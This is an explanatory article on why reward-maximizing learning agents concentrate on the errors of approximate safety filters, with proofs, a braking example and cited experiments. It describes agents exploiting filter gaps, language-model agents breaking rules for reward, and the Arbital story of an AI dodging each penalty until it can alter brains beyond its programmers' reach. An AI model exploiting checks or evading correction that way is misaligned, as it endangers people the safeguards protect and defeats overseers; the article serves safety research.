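# How Reward-Maximizing Policies Find the Errors of Approximate Safety Filters

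## Safety filters and the errors of approximate ones

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls. The controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The filter passes the action on if it classifies the action as safe, and otherwise sends a different one. Engineers have put such filters on cars, quadrotors and walking robots. Researchers also use them in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, so that the agent's mistakes do not destroy the robot. Safety filters are attractive because engineers can build them without knowing the task, and can train the agent for the task without building safety into its reward.

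That separation holds in full only for a perfect filter. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in their review *The Safety Filter* that computing a perfect filter is intractable for most robots of practical interest. Engineers therefore use approximate filters, many of them neural networks, and these let some harmful actions through. Where those actions also bring reward, training can lead the agent to them.

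### States, policies and the safe set

The usual model of a learning agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of one run is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, $J(\pi)$.

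Two policies in the same environment can see quite different parts of it. A cautious driving policy spends nearly all its time in the middle of the lane, while one that cuts corners spends a good share of it near the curb. The visitation distribution captures this difference by giving the (discounted) share of time that a policy spends in each state:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

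The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. The expected return is then a weighted average of the reward, scaled by a constant:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

With the rewards fixed, training can raise the return only by shifting visits towards pairs of state and action that pay more.

The designer specifies a failure set $F$ of states to avoid, such as collisions, and a safety violation is an entry into $F$. Checking only whether the next state lies in $F$ is not enough, because failure may become unavoidable before the system reaches $F$. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car traveling at 80 km/h one meter from the curb, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. The paper calls such states irrecoverable. The safe set $\Omega$ contains only the states from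 which some sequence of actions avoids a violation forever, so it excludes irrecoverable states as well as $F$. (Control engineers also use the term for smaller sets with the same property; here it means the largest one.) The shape of $\Omega$ depends on the dynamics as well as the obstacles. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes it for a simulated car on a race track and shows that it shrinks inward from the edge of the track as speed rises, since a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

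An action is safe in a state $s \in \Omega$ if every next state it can produce is also in $\Omega$. The set of safe actions in $s$ is $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

### How a filter works

A safety filter is a map $\phi$ that takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action that the system executes. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call a filter perfect if, at every state $s$ in the safe set, its output $\phi(s,a)$ is always in the set of safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, and it returns $a$ unchanged whenever $a$ is already safe. They prove that if the filter is perfect and every episode starts in the safe set, the agent commits no violation at any point in training, however hard it maximizes reward. They also prove that the best policy it can learn, when run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy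 that avoids violations without a filter.

Hsu and colleagues divide every filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that decides what to execute. A braking filter described in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) is a simple example. Its monitor computes how much room would remain if the car started braking now, and its fallback is to brake. When the room falls below a threshold, the filter blends the driving policy's command with the braking command. The four kinds of filter below differ mainly in what the monitor computes and what it needs to do so.

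*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a shield that masks actions it considers too risky. The user first writes a small model of the environment that keeps only the features relevant to safety. Software then computes a risk for each state and action, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and afterwards behaves as safely as the model allows. The user sets a limit on this risk; in one of the paper's code examples it is 5 percent over 15 steps. At run time, a translation function converts the agent's current observation into a state of the model, the shield removes every action whose risk exceeds the limit, and the agent picks from the rest. If no actions remain, the shield permits the least risky ones. A variant lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is too risky. The guarantees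 are rigorous, but they apply only to the model. A person writes both the model and the translation function, and if the model omits a slippery patch of floor, or the translation rounds a position into the wrong cell, the shield uses risks that are wrong for the real environment.

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the future safety cost, or the probability of failure, of taking an action in a state. Sue and colleagues train theirs on a separate safety reward, so high values mean safe, whereas in a critic that estimates cost they mean dangerous. The reward is positive outside the unsafe region, grows with distance from it, and becomes a heavy penalty on entry. They scale the penalty so that discounting cannot shrink it, which should give recoverable states a positive value and irrecoverable ones a negative value. The filter allows a proposed action if its value exceeds a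 threshold and otherwise executes the action with the highest value. Sue and colleagues prove that with the exact value function and a threshold of zero, the filtered system never leaves the safe set. The method needs no model of the dynamics, only recorded transitions and a label for unsafe states. In practice a network approximates the exact function, and training can bias its errors towards underestimating danger. They acknowledge that the filter then loses its guarantee, and they raise the threshold to compensate.

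A barrier-function filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies its safety condition. A barrier function is non-negative on the safe set, and the condition restricts actions so that the function's value doesn't fall too fast as it nears zero. At each control cycle, the filter searches the actions that meet this condition for the one closest to the proposal. If a car steers slightly too sharply towards a wall, for example, the filter makes the turn slightly gentler. The filter needs a model of the dynamics and a valid barrier function, which is hard to find because no general recipe exists. Wang and colleagues built a barrier function for their race car from its distance to the edge of the track. It marked many states as safe that were outside the true safe set, because it ignored the limits on how hard the car can brake and turn. These errors came from a formula, with no learning involved.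 Neural versions replace the formula with a network, which adds fitting errors.

A reachability filter switches to a fallback policy at the last moment. It relies on a value function $V(s)$, the smallest distance to the failure set that the system will ever have if it starts in $s$ and does its best to stay away. For a deterministic system in which action $a$ leads from $s$ to $f(s,a)$, the function satisfies

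$$V(s) = \min\{\,l(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\,\}$$

where $l(s)$ is the present distance to failure, negative inside the failure set. The safe set is exactly the set where $V$ is non-negative. The filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to and checks the sign of $V$ there. If it is negative, the filter executes the action that keeps $V$ as high as possible. One can solve the equation numerically on a grid, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues' car has five, and their grid already had about 159 million points. Beyond roughly six variables engineers train a network to approximate $V$, often from a simulator, and some compute it inside a learned world model, whose prediction errors then come on top.

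Even an exact function would leave some sources of error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a filter also needs up-to-date estimates of the state, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimization fails.

### False acceptance, false rejection and the gap

An approximate filter can err in two ways. A false acceptance passes an unsafe action, and a false rejection blocks a safe one. The consequences differ:

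| | Filter passes the action | Filter replaces the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is safe** | Correct. The system stays in the safe set. | False rejection. The system stays in the safe set, but the agent may lose reward. |
| **Action is unsafe** | False acceptance. The system can leave the safe set, and a violation can follow. | Correct. The system stays in the safe set. |

The table assumes that replacements are safe. If every replacement is safe, a system that starts in the safe set can leave it only through a false acceptance. The assumption can fail in Sue and colleagues' filter, where the same network evaluates the proposal and selects the replacement, so one error can affect both.

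The gap is the set of state-action pairs that an approximate filter accepts although they lead to a safety violation. In symbols,

$$G = \{(s,a) : s \in \Omega,\ \phi(s,a) = a,\ a \notin A_{\text{safe}}(s)\}$$

In a deterministic environment, entering $G$ makes a violation certain. In a stochastic one, it means that no later policy can rule a violation out. Either way, the violation may come much later than the step that caused it. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) illustrates this with a chain of states in which every available action leads to the next state and the last state is a disaster. A filter whose training labels mark only the final transition as bad will block an action at the end of the chain, where blocking cannot help, and will keep accepting the action that led into the chain.

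The theory of safety filters deliberately treats the two errors unequally. In Hsu and colleagues' definition, a monitor may approve only safe actions, but it may reject safe actions as well as dangerous ones. A filter that never lets a robot move can satisfy this definition. False rejections still matter because they can keep a robot from doing its task. The same review describes prototype driverless cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a merge onto the highway that counted as safe.

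Different constructions lean towards different errors. Shperberg and colleagues keep a table of every catastrophic pair that any agent has met and forbid exactly those. With correct labels such a table never blocks a safe action, and its gap consists of every mistake that no agent has yet made. They also discuss storing the pairs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never loses an entry but sometimes reports one that was never there. It would block some safe actions and still let no recorded mistake through. A neural network trained on the same pairs can generalize to mistakes nobody has made, at the price of both kinds of error, including repeats of mistakes already in its data. (They use "false positive" for a blocked safe action. Since the phrase could as easily mean the opposite, "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are safer terms.)

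Oh and colleagues observed the effects of false acceptances during training. They trained agents to drive a simulated three-wheeled car, either to a goal among pillars or around a circle inside a square wall, with two filters that shared the same learned fallback policy. One filter relied on the learned value function. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car reached a known safe condition such as a full stop. Across five random seeds on both tasks, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, which the researchers attributed to approximation error in the network, but fewer than either of two baselines without a filter. Despite its stricter check, the simulating filter gave nearly the same return as the value-based one on the first task and a higher return on the second. These results depend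 on favorable conditions, since the car can always stop, stopping is safe, and the filter had a simulator to look ahead with. Many systems for which people train a safety critic have neither a simple safe stop nor a faithful simulator.

### Accuracy and the data behind it

The size of the gap matters less than how often a policy enters it, which the usual error measurements don't show. Designers typically measure a learned filter's error on its training data, or on held-out data from the same source, and some earlier policy produced that data. Sue and colleagues train the safety critic on transitions gathered while the task policy and the safety policy learn together, then present the finished filter as valid for any task policy. That is true of the exact function, but the learned function has been fitted only to the states those two policies visited.

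Wang and colleagues describe the same dependence for learned barrier functions. They trained one on rollouts of a controller that follows the center line of the track. They note that if the data-collecting policy stabilizes the system, its data will cluster around the points where the system settles, so they sample the starting states of the rollouts more heavily to spread the coverage. Networks that approximate the reachability value are commonly trained on points drawn uniformly from the whole state space instead. That removes the dependence on a policy, but a uniform average gives little weight to the thin band along the edge of the safe set, where an error changes whether a state is classified as safe. Wang and colleagues suggest denser sampling near the edge of the track, but they did not try it.

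Some learned critics have statistical guarantees, but according to Hsu and colleagues, these require that training and deployment conditions come from the same distribution. A new policy can break that requirement even if the environment stays the same, because it has its own visitation distribution.

Suppose a test set of one million state-action pairs, gathered by a careful driving policy, contains 100 pairs from the gap, all from one corner that the policy seldom took fast. The false acceptance rate on that data is 0.01 percent. A second policy takes the corner at speed on every lap, and a lap lasts 200 steps. It enters the gap on 0.5 percent of steps, fifty times the measured rate, and in a deterministic simulator it crashes on every lap. The filter and $G$ are the same in both cases. If the careful policy had never taken the corner fast, the test set would have contained no errors, and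 the second policy would have crashed just as often.

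## Why maximizing reward leads to the filter's errors

The example of the two driving policies doesn't explain why the second one took the corner at speed. If taking it at speed brought more reward, training would have pushed the policy to do so, and the filter's one error would have shaped how the car drove. The argument for this is easiest to follow by starting with a filter that has no errors, where maximizing reward does no harm.

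### The theorem for a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues treat a perfect filter as part of the environment, so proposing action $a$ in state $s$ has the consequences and the reward of $\phi(s,a)$. Their theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the safe set is non-empty and closed, and that every training episode starts in the safe set. It also assumes that the rewards are bounded, that the dynamics and rewards are regular enough for expected values to exist, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time.

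The theorem rules out violations during training and also covers convergence. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment, because that environment is itself such a process. A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible in the filtered environment also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return in the original environment, when run through the same filter.

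The proof of that last claim compares two equations. Let $U(s)$ be the highest expected return from state $s$. In the filtered environment it satisfies

$$U(s) = \sup_{a \in A}\{\, r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[U(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)] \,\}$$

and for policies that may use only safe actions it satisfies

$$U(s) = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[U(s') \mid s,a] \,\}$$

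Because the filter is perfect, $\phi(s,a)$ runs over exactly the safe actions as $a$ runs over all actions. Both equations maximize over the same set, and each has only one solution, so the solutions are equal.

Oh and colleagues' experiments could only approximate this setting. Their simulated car gives 40 sensor readings per step on one task and 72 on the other, too many for an exact value function. They set the value-based filter's threshold by trying several values on each task and keeping the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. Every agent trained for 100,000 steps when driving to a goal and 150,000 when circling, and the filtered agents' returns leveled off within those steps, at or above those of the unfiltered agents. Only the simulating filter is valid for this car, so the theorem does not cover the value-based one. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a task policy through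 a learned filter and keeps safety out of the reward, includes the same caveat that the equivalence is no guarantee for the deployed controller, because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

### Extra reward has to come through the gap

Now suppose the filter makes errors but its replacements are still safe. Let $J_{\text{safe}}$ be the return of the best safe policy. If training produces a policy $\pi$ that earns more than $J_{\text{safe}}$ when run through the filter, then $\pi$ must sometimes enter the gap. Otherwise, the filter would pass only safe actions and replace the rest with safe ones, so the executed behavior would be that of a safe policy, which cannot earn more than $J_{\text{safe}}$.

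The same reasoning gives a minimum for how often $\pi$ enters the gap. Compare $\pi$ with a cautious copy that behaves identically until $\pi$ is about to enter the gap, at step $T$, and acts safely from then on. The copy is safe, so it earns at most $J_{\text{safe}}$. Up to step $T$ the two earn the same, and afterwards they differ by at most $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ per step, the range of the reward. Therefore

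$$J(\pi) - J_{\text{safe}} \le \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]\,\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma^T$ counts as zero in runs that never enter the gap. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. A policy that beats the best safe one by 5 must then enter the gap in at least 5 percent of its runs. The true share will usually be much higher, because a gap action rarely turns the worst possible reward into the best for the rest of the run.

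The converse does not hold, because an agent can enter the gap by accident and earn less as a result. False rejections can also make false acceptances more attractive by removing safe alternatives. If the filter blocks the best safe route, the agent has to choose between a worse safe route and a route through the gap. The route through the gap can then earn the most reward available, even if it earns less than $J_{\text{safe}}$. For example, if a highway filter rejects every safe merge and wrongly accepts one dangerous merge, the dangerous merge is the only way onto the highway.

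Comparing returns is a rough way to check whether an agent exploits a learned filter's errors. An agent that earns more under the learned filter than under a valid, permissive one is probably exploiting the learned filter's errors. Oh and colleagues' agents showed no sign of this, since they earned no more under the value-based filter than under the simulating one.

### Average error is an average over someone else's states

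A simple bound relates the false acceptance rates that two policies meet. Let $d^\pi(s,a) = d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ be the share of time in which $\pi$ is in state $s$ and proposes $a$, and let $\rho$ be the policy that produced the test data. The rate that $\pi$ meets is

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in G} d^\pi(s,a) \;\le\; C \sum_{(s,a)\in G} d^\rho(s,a), \qquad C = \max_{(s,a)\in G}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^\rho(s,a)}$$

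In the driving example, $C$ was 50. If $\rho$ never visits some part of the gap, $C$ is infinite and the measured rate gives no bound. The filter's builder can measure the sum on the right but not $C$, because $\pi$ doesn't exist yet when the filter is tested. Training then selects $\pi$ for high reward, which increases $C$ if visiting the gap raises reward.

A filter that scores well on average can also be poor at comparing actions within one state. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, trained six safety critics on short action sequences that a robot policy proposed in simulated manipulation tasks. Five of the critics saw the proposed sequence, and they reached an AUROC of 0.778 to 0.864 when tested across many states. (AUROC is the probability that a critic gives a random unsafe case a higher risk than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance.) The sixth critic saw only the state but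 also scored 0.864, so the test mostly measured how dangerous the state was. When Bolla compared 16 candidate sequences from the same state, the five critics scored between 0.551 and 0.560. An agent that picks among actions in one state would therefore face a nearly random filter. The critics may have lacked the right data, since only 1,641 of their 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe candidates. Bolla also did not train a policy against them.

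### The parallel with learned reward functions

The closest formal parallel concerns agents that maximize a reward function learned from data. Lukas's *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* summarizes a mathematical analysis for a 2025 machine learning conference. The analysis measures a trained policy by its regret, which is the gap between its true return and the best possible return, divided by the range of possible returns. A data distribution counts as safe if every reward model with a small enough average error on that data leads to a policy with low regret.

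The analysis proves that a distribution fails this test whenever the data barely covers the behavior of some bad policy. The proof assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. It uses a reward model that is correct everywhere except on the state-action pairs the bad policy visits, where it always gives 1. Under this model the bad policy collects the maximum reward at every step, so no policy beats it. The model's average error is at most $m$, the share of the data that falls on those pairs. If $m$ is one in a million, a model with an average error of at most one in a million can make the worst policy look best.

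Data that covers every state-action pair is safe if the reward model's error on it is small enough. But the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest pair, so in a large environment it is too small to achieve. And if many bad policies visit entirely separate pairs, no data distribution is safe, because with $n$ such policies, the pairs visited by at least one of them make up no more than $1/n$ of the data. Lukas stresses that these results are worst-case. They prove that a harmful reward model with a small error exists, but don't establish how likely training is to produce one.

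The coverage part of the argument applies to filters almost unchanged. If the unsafe actions of some policy make up a share $m$ of the test data, a filter can wrongly accept all of them and still have a false acceptance rate of at most $m$ on that data. The incentive is different, however. An inflated reward draws the agent towards the error even when the true reward there is poor, whereas a false acceptance only leaves a route open. The agent takes that route only if the task reward, which may be entirely correct, makes it worthwhile. For example, a filter could wrongly allow a car to drive into a wall far from its goal for years without causing a crash. But a filter's errors can also be more serious, because regret builds up step by step, while a single false acceptance can make a violation certain.

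In many engineering problems, checking the true constraint takes a lot of resources, so engineers fit a model of it and use an optimizer to find the best decision that satisfies the model. They can add a margin with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set an error bound that holds with a chosen frequency. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a bound can hold at exactly that frequency for random decisions and still put no limit on how often the optimizer's decision breaks the constraint.

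The proof uses a small example. A decision is a point $(u,v)$ in the unit square, and the true constraint is $u + v \le 1$. The learned constraint omits $u$ and requires only $v \le 1$. Adding a margin that covers the model's error at 90 percent of random points tightens this to about $v \le 0.1$. Every objective in the example favors a large $v$, so the optimizer always chooses $v = 0.1$. Some objectives also favor a small $u$ and lead to $(0, 0.1)$, which is feasible. The others favor a large $u$ and lead to $(1, 0.1)$, which violates the true constraint. If 80 percent of the objectives favor a large $u$, 80 percent of the decisions are infeasible. Raising the coverage to 99 percent moves the infeasible decision to $(1, 0.01)$, which still violates the constraint.

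### Many chances at a rare error

An agent that seeks reward has many chances to find a mistake in the filter, and it needs to find only one. Suppose $n$ unsafe actions would each earn more reward than any safe action, and the filter accepts each of them independently with probability $p$. The probability that the filter accepts at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$.

With $p$ at 1 percent, that chance is 63 percent for $n = 100$ and 95 percent for $n = 300$, even though the filter classifies 99 out of 100 unsafe actions correctly. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent only raises the number of actions needed for a 95 percent chance to about 3,000. An episode with hundreds of steps and a continuous range of steering angles can easily offer that many.

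Real errors are correlated. A network that misjudges one steering angle will usually misjudge the angles next to it, so a hundred similar actions may amount to only a few independent chances of an error. If all the errors coincided perfectly, the probability of at least one would stay at 1 percent however large $n$ was. But when clustered errors do occur, they cover a wider patch of actions, so a learner that varies its actions at random finds them sooner and can use them more reliably.

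### A braking example

A vehicle travels at 10 m/s and must stop before a line. The filter's formula uses a braking rate of 5 m/s², but on this road the brakes manage only 4. A vehicle at speed $v$ with braking rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the filter lets the vehicle wait to brake until it is 10 m from the line. The true stopping distance is 12.5 m, so if the vehicle waits as long as the filter allows, it stops 2.5 m past the line.

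The vehicle enters the gap described in the previous section when it passes the 12.5 m mark without braking at full force. After that, a violation is certain. The filter keeps accepting the vehicle's actions for another 2.5 m and then brakes at full force, too late to prevent the violation.

A cautious policy that starts to brake 15 m from the line, gently enough to stop exactly at it, never meets this error, and any number of test runs with it would give the filter a perfect record. Now pay a policy only for reaching the line sooner. The time it takes to cover the last 15 m depends on where it starts to brake:

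| Braking starts | Time to the line | Speed at the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m before | 3.0 s | 0 | Stops at the line |
| 12.5 m before | 2.75 s | 0 | Stops at the line, at the limit of the brakes |
| 12 m before | 2.3 s | 2 m/s | Overshoots by 0.5 m |
| 10 m before | 1.9 s | 4.5 m/s | Overshoots by 2.5 m |

The best safe policy takes 2.75 seconds, and any faster policy uses the gap, as the general argument predicts. The incentive also gets stronger at the edge of the safe set. Before the 12.5 m mark, braking a meter later saves a tenth of a second, but going half a meter past the mark saves nearly half a second because the vehicle no longer has to stop before it gets its reward.

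Suppose the policy initially brakes at around 15 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. It then brakes too late on about 0.6 percent of its runs. Those runs are the fastest, so learning makes them more frequent, and the braking point moves towards the line until the filter steps in at 10 m. By the end of training, the policy encounters the filter's error on every run, even though the filter has not changed. A margin of 2.5 m would remove the error at this speed.

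### When the effect occurs

Training concentrates on the filter's errors only if the unsafe behavior they let through earns more reward than the safe behavior the filter allows, the agent reaches that unsafe behavior while exploring, and the violation reduces the agent's reward too little to cancel the gain.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gives the condition under which language-model agents earn more reward by breaking an explicit rule, for example by using an external service beyond an authorized allowance. Let $V_c$ be the highest reward obtainable within the rule and $V_s$ the highest obtainable by breaking it. Breaking the rule earns more reward if $V_s > V_c$. With a fixed penalty for any violation, the best rule-following behavior is optimal only if the penalty exceeds $V_s - V_c$. Shen's experiments have no safety filter, but the same comparison applies to the braking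 policy. If that policy loses one point per second, the penalty must exceed about 0.87 points, the difference between 2.75 and 1.88 seconds. With a penalty of 0.5, the policy still earns the most reward by overshooting.

If a policy gains no reward by entering the gap, the gap does no more harm than its size suggests. For example, a braking policy rewarded for a smooth ride instead of a fast one gains nothing by overshooting. It enters the gap only through random variation, and training tends to make this rarer.

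Limited exploration is a weaker barrier. If the braking point starts at 15 m and varies by only a centimeter, no run enters the gap at first. But each run that brakes slightly later is slightly faster, so the policy reaches the gap in small steps. A gap is likely to stay hidden only if the actions around it earn low reward or are rejected by the filter. Even then, the policy may find it with longer training or a different random seed. Shen saw violations emerge on tasks where the untrained model had committed none in the recorded attempts, so the absence of violations at the start of training is weak evidence that there will be none at the end.

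When violations reduce reward enough, the learner avoids the gap. Oh and colleagues trained one agent without a filter on the same driving tasks and ended each episode at the first violation, which cut off all further reward. Its cumulative violations rose early in training, then leveled off as it learned to avoid them. Episodes also ended on violation for the filtered agents, so an agent under the error-prone value-based filter had an incentive to avoid the gap. Its low number of violations may be due to that rule as well as to the filter.

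Ending the episode punishes the agent only if it expected more reward. The braking policy has already collected its reward when it crosses the line, so it loses nothing. Delay also weakens punishment, and violations often come long after the false acceptance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty that arrives 100 steps after the action that caused it counts for 37 percent of its size.

Punishment also works better before the agent has found the gap than afterwards. If crossing the line in the braking example carries a penalty of 1 point, braking at 12.5 m loses 2.75 points and braking at 10 m loses 2.88, so stopping safely is better. A policy that already brakes at 10 m may never discover this. Braking at 11 m loses 3.03 points and braking at 12 m loses 3.3, because the vehicle is slower and still crosses the line. Small changes therefore lower the reward all the way to the edge of the safe set.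 Consistent with this, Shen found that continued training with a penalty only partly removed violations that agents had already learned, though other explanations are possible.

The filter's error remains after the learner moves away from it, so training another agent with the same filter but a different task reward can lead that agent back to the error.

### Telling reward-driven concentration from distribution shift

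A filter can also do worse under a new policy simply because the policy goes to places the filter's training data did not cover. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent switches between a goal-seeking policy and a safety policy according to a learned estimate of risk. In one failed run on a cart that balances a pole, the agent switched to the safety policy before the mistake and failed anyway. According to the paper, this happened because the goal-seeking policy heads for states that the safety policy rarely visited in pretraining. The goals happened to lie there, and nothing made the misjudged states more attractive than the correctly judged ones around them.

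More data from the new region may be enough to correct for a shift, but under reward-driven concentration the agent keeps searching for whatever errors remain.

To tell the two apart, an experimenter can freeze the filter, train a policy through it, and save copies of the policy at several points during training. The experimenter then runs each copy from the same starting states and counts false acceptances per thousand steps. This requires knowing which accepted actions were unsafe. In a small simulator, the experimenter can check this by computing the safe set on a grid. Counting violations instead is cruder, because a run may end before an unsafe action leads to a violation.

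The counts mean little without a reference policy. The policy that produced the filter's training data gives the starting rate, but a difference from it could come from either cause. Two further comparisons are more telling. One replaces the trained policy's choice, in the states it visits, with a random action that the filter also accepts. The other trains a second policy for the same number of steps, through the same filter, on a reward that gives unsafe actions no advantage. The two explanations predict different results:

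| Measurement | Distribution shift alone | Reward-driven concentration |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances as training continues | Change while the policy moves to new states, then level off | Rise as the policy finds errors that pay |
| Compared with random accepted actions in the same states | About as many | More |
| With a reward that gives unsafe actions no advantage | About as many, if the policy visits the same states | Fewer |

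No published experiment seems to have run this whole test with a reinforcement learning agent and a frozen learned filter, though several cover parts of it. The most complete, by Thind and colleagues, used an optimizer instead of a learning agent on a simulated chemical reactor, a simulated chemical plant and a model of a water network. Without a margin, the optimizer's decisions broke the true constraint for 37 to 51 percent of objectives, depending on the problem. With a margin that covered about 90 percent of random inputs, the range was 35 to 49 percent, and in 6 of 15 runs the margin led to slightly more violations.

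In a separate study on the two chemical problems, they controlled for position by comparing the optimizer's decisions with random points equally close to the edge of the allowed region. Coverage at the optimizer's decisions fell below 90 percent in 26 of 30 runs, and in the worst run it was 17 percent. In almost every run it was 12 to 70 percentage points lower than at the matched points. So closeness to the edge, where one would expect a model to be less accurate, does not explain the loss. They then varied the optimization pressure by adding a term that pulled the optimizer towards a fixed safe point. As they strengthened the pull, coverage recovered, reaching 100 percent in 28 of the 30 runs. This is good evidence that the optimizer's choice causes the loss. However, an optimizer solves each problem afresh, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to come across the error during training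 and learn to repeat it.

Shen provides evidence from reinforcement learning, using fixed rule checks that record violations but do not block them. On tasks that limited the number of external requests, a small language model broke the rule and profited from it in 12.5 percent of attempts before training and 70.8 percent after training on task reward alone. The same training with a penalty for violations brought the rate to zero, which is the comparison with a changed reward that the test requires. When only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the rate of profitable violations rose from 18.8 percent early in training to 97.9 percent after 128 updates. Each rate comes from 48 attempts with one 4-billion-parameter model, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the differences are large.

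*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) comes closest to measuring the right quantity in a learned filter. Its method, FOCAL, learns from a fixed data set and uses critics to pick among candidate actions. The paper reports that some unsafe actions pass as feasible at this step, but it gives the rate only for the trained policy, so it doesn't show whether training raised it. The paper also proves a bound that loosens as training puts more weight on reward, which lets the policy's training targets move further from data actions that the critic rates as feasible. The bound is an upper limit on the critic's estimate of danger, and the true danger could be larger.

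*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small instance of this effect. In most of its environments, a shield built from a learned model allowed about as many violations as an oracle shield. In an aircraft environment, the agent under the learned shield earned slightly more reward through slightly riskier behavior. The method kept updating the shield during training, so the result reflects both the agent's adaptation to the shield and changes in the shield.

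## Goodhart's law and the nearest unblocked strategy

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, describe a similar problem that can arise without a robot or a filter, called the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's article *Nearest unblocked strategy* considers an AI that ranks its options by some criterion and puts option $X$ at the top. The programmers dislike $X$ and add a penalty that they think covers it. The new best option may then be $X'$, the option most similar to $X$ that does not trigger the penalty.

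### Patching one behavior at a time

The article's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers give it more computing power, it considers giving people heroin. They notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for doing so. A slightly smarter version plans to use cocaine. The programmers penalize every prohibited drug, and the AI plans to develop a new one not on the list. They penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do so, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. But once the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it finds the option of altering people's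 brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

Every penalty in this story works as written, since the AI never does what the programmers have penalized. The quiet period at the end lasts only while the AI has few options. A policy under a safety filter also gains options when it trains for longer or explores more widely.

Arbital gives three conditions under which the problem should recur. The system must be searching for options that serve its goal, so that whatever made $X$ attractive can make its neighbors attractive too. The domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbors. And the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they value in that domain. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich enough, because a person can check every square and confirm that no other square works like the center. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact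 definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching how it evaluates positions.

Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind, so the outcome for a filtered agent depends on the other two conditions. Oh and colleagues' perfect filter avoids the problem because it has an exact definition of a safe action. A network trained on examples of crashes has no such definition, and a robot with a continuous range of actions has infinitely many alternatives close to any blocked action.

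A commenter named Paul accepted the reasoning but doubted its importance. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes something and rules out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because the design looked doomed. Engineers do build something close to this when they use reinforcement learning with a safety filter. They can argue that the filter need not be ad hoc, because the dynamics and the failure set determine the safe set, which they can try to compute. For a learned filter, the strength of that argument depends on how accurately the filter approximates the safe set. Arbital recommends letting an AI act only within conservative categories of approved strategies, rather than allowing everything not banned. One filter in Oh and colleagues' experiments, which simulated each action followed by a full stop, comes close to this because it accepted only what it could check.

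In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong explains why the neighbors of a banned behavior probably score well. The AI attempted the banned behavior because it scored well, so high-scoring behaviors are likely to lie close to it. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase in its hurry. The programmers forbid breaking white vases, the robot breaks a blue one, and the list of forbidden colors grows. Armstrong suggests having the robot treat these patches as examples and learn the general rule behind them, which is not to break vases. Even the first patch takes some learning, he notes, because it has to cover white vases in every location and every kind of lighting. He leaves open whether patches about vases, cats and bleach on paintings could ever teach a robot not to imprison small children. (In a later comment he wrote that he no longer really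 agreed with the post, without going into which part.)

One argument for optimism in the comments under the post is that neural networks tend to fit simple rules first, and a rule against breaking vases is simpler than a list of colors. The reply is that this tendency works against the designer wherever the unwanted rule is simpler.

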